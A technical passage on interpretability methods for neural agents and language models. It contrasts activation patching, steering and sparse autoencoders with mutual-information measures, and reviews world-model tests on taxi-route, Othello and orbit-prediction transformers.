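Patching and mutual information can disagree completely. Suppose that two memory cells store a block's size in one of three ways, and that the experimenter patches cells from runs with a large block into runs with a small one:

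| Cells and motor | Bits in A | Bits in B | Bits in both | Runs changed by patching A | By patching B | By patching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the size, motor reads only A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both copy the size, motor needs both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cells agree if the block is large, motor checks agreement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two agents have the same information in every cell but respond differently to patches. In the third, neither cell carries any information about size, yet patching either one changes half of the runs. Mutual information measures how much the cells reveal about size over all the situations in the test ensemble, which patching does not measure.

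**Steering** needs a direction in the activations, a place to add it and a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

The direction v can come from a probe, as in the Sokoban and Othello experiments, or from the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. A change in behaviour after intervening along v shows that the network responds to this direction, but not that the network normally sets it correctly. A maze agent that had forgotten where the treasure was might still turn up or down according to a location written into its memory. The mutual information between its unedited memory and the treasure's location would be zero.

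**Sparse autoencoders** need neither paired runs nor labels, only a large collection of activations. The autoencoder is a second network that turns each list of activations x into a much longer list of features f and then reconstructs the original:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts the weights to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second keeps most features at zero for any given input, and λ sets how strongly. Training produces a dictionary of directions and a record of which few are active for each input. The experimenter then examines the inputs that activate a feature to work out what it stands for, much as Klyubin and colleagues mapped the starting cells for each memory state.

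Mutual information can help with this last step by ranking candidate variables for each feature, and it can also reveal variables the features omit. By the data processing inequality, the features can carry less information about a variable than the activations do, but not more. Losing a variable that changes the activations only slightly adds little to the reconstruction error, so training can discard it even if the agent's decisions depend on it. If a probe recovers the variable from x but not from x̂, the autoencoder has lost it, at least for probes of that kind.

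### When an edit leaves the normal range

An edited network is useful evidence about the original only if the two work in roughly the same way. Suppose a unit h is −1 after a small block and 1 after a large one, and a motor unit computes max(0, h − 2). In ordinary runs the motor unit stays at zero, so block size has no effect on it. If an experimenter raises h to 5, the motor unit rises to 3 and the agent turns, because the edit has activated a connection that plays no part in normal behaviour.

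Patching can also combine activations that are each normal but cannot otherwise occur together. In the first two agents in the patching table, the two cells always match in undisturbed runs. Patching one cell makes them differ, so the result shows how the motor responds to a state that never otherwise occurs.

Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their edits. Weak edits changed too little, while strong ones lowered the success rate, which the researchers attribute to activations moving outside the network's normal range. Writing the long route onto additional squares helped when the edits were weak and did harm when they were strong. An experimenter who tried only strong edits might conclude that the agent ignores its plan.

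Their measure of success provides some protection, because the agent still had to solve the puzzle, which a network merely damaged by the edit would seldom do. The Othello experiments have the same protection, because the network had to predict the right set of legal moves for the edited board. Good results on impossible boards are especially convincing because the training data contained no such boards. Results for random vectors of the same length and for a range of edit strengths are worth reporting in any such experiment, as is a comparison of the edited activations with those from ordinary runs.

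### Correct positions and an impossible map

A probe may be able to decode a network's state even if the network has no coherent model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consists of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and the network learns to predict the next direction. The street map has 4,580 intersections. Vafa and colleagues generated the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and as random walks.

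Nearly every turn that the trained networks predicted was possible, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. These figures also imply a large amount of mutual information. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain about a variable with K values when a probe is wrong with probability ε:

H(E|M) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

Here h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If all intersections were equally common, the taxi's position would have an entropy of 12.16 bits, and an error rate of 9% would leave at most 1.53 bits of uncertainty about it. The activations would then carry at least 10.6 bits about the position.

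Producing valid next moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in which much longer sequences of moves are legal.

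Their own tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, and the score is the share of such pairs that the network treats alike. The distinction test takes two different states and the continuations that are possible from only the first. Precision is the share of continuations the network puts in this group that belong there, and recall is the share of the group that the network finds.

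| Training routes | Probe accuracy (%) | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with 10% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Altered shortest paths | 92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100 |

The last column shows how often each network still completed a valid route when Vafa and colleagues gave each of its turns a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one. All three networks completed valid routes at least 96% of the time without these detours, but the two trained on shortest paths almost always failed with them.

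Let E be the true state, including the destination, and let Y be the set of continuations that the network accepts. If the network passes the compression test perfectly, H(Y|E) = 0, so the continuations it accepts depend only on the state and not on the route to it. Passing the distinction test perfectly means that H(E|Y) = 0, so different states have different sets of accepted continuations. The distinction test requires full information about the state, but a network can have that information and still fail both tests, which is why decoding misses the problem.

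Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some of its streets had physically impossible directions, and others would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network still handled detours very well despite failing half of the compression tests, so a lack of coherence doesn't always harm performance.

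Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random legal games did well on both compression and distinction. The one trained on championship games did badly on both, and its games broke down immediately after detours. Li and colleagues' earlier results had already suggested a weakness, since their best nonlinear probes got 9.4% of squares wrong on the championship version, compared with 1.7% on the other. Nanda and colleagues edited the version that passed, so Vafa and colleagues' criticism does not undermine the editing result.

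The tests also have a weakness, which is that they depend on a chosen threshold. Language models give every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted only if each step had a probability of at least 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their approach with adversarial sequences and avoids such thresholds. It also warns that a probe can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound.

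Vafa's later work, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests a network by repeatedly fitting it to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model and examining how it extrapolates. If the network has learned that world model, it should favour functions that depend only on the world model's states. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well, but the law of gravity implied by its extrapolations made no physical sense.

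*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the result depends on how many past positions the network receives. Given the last 100, a transformer fitted ellipses and computed their dimensions internally, as Kepler might have done. Given only the last two, it computed gravitational forces. Two positions are enough for Newton's laws, which determine the next position from the current position and velocity. The first network therefore had a usable description of orbits that a probe for forces alone would have missed, just as a linear probe for black and white misses the Othello board. The reply uses a simpler setup than the original, with one time scale instead of two, so it shows how such a failure can arise but not that this was the cause in every case.

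*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) raises the same concern in robotics, arguing that good predictions of the next step can be misleading about which states a model distinguishes. The evaluations it reviews include video quality, errors in the path of a robot's gripper, probing, success at planning, and Vafa and colleagues' two tests. None of these measures is in bits. The blind-navigation, Sokoban and Othello studies likewise report overlaps, F1 scores and error rates, and Balcells and colleagues, who decoded beliefs from language models, report R². Researchers who train a probe to predict probabilities could report the lower bound from its cross-entropy with little extra work. Readers usually can't calculate this bound from an F1 score, which doesn't record the probability the probe assigned to each answer.
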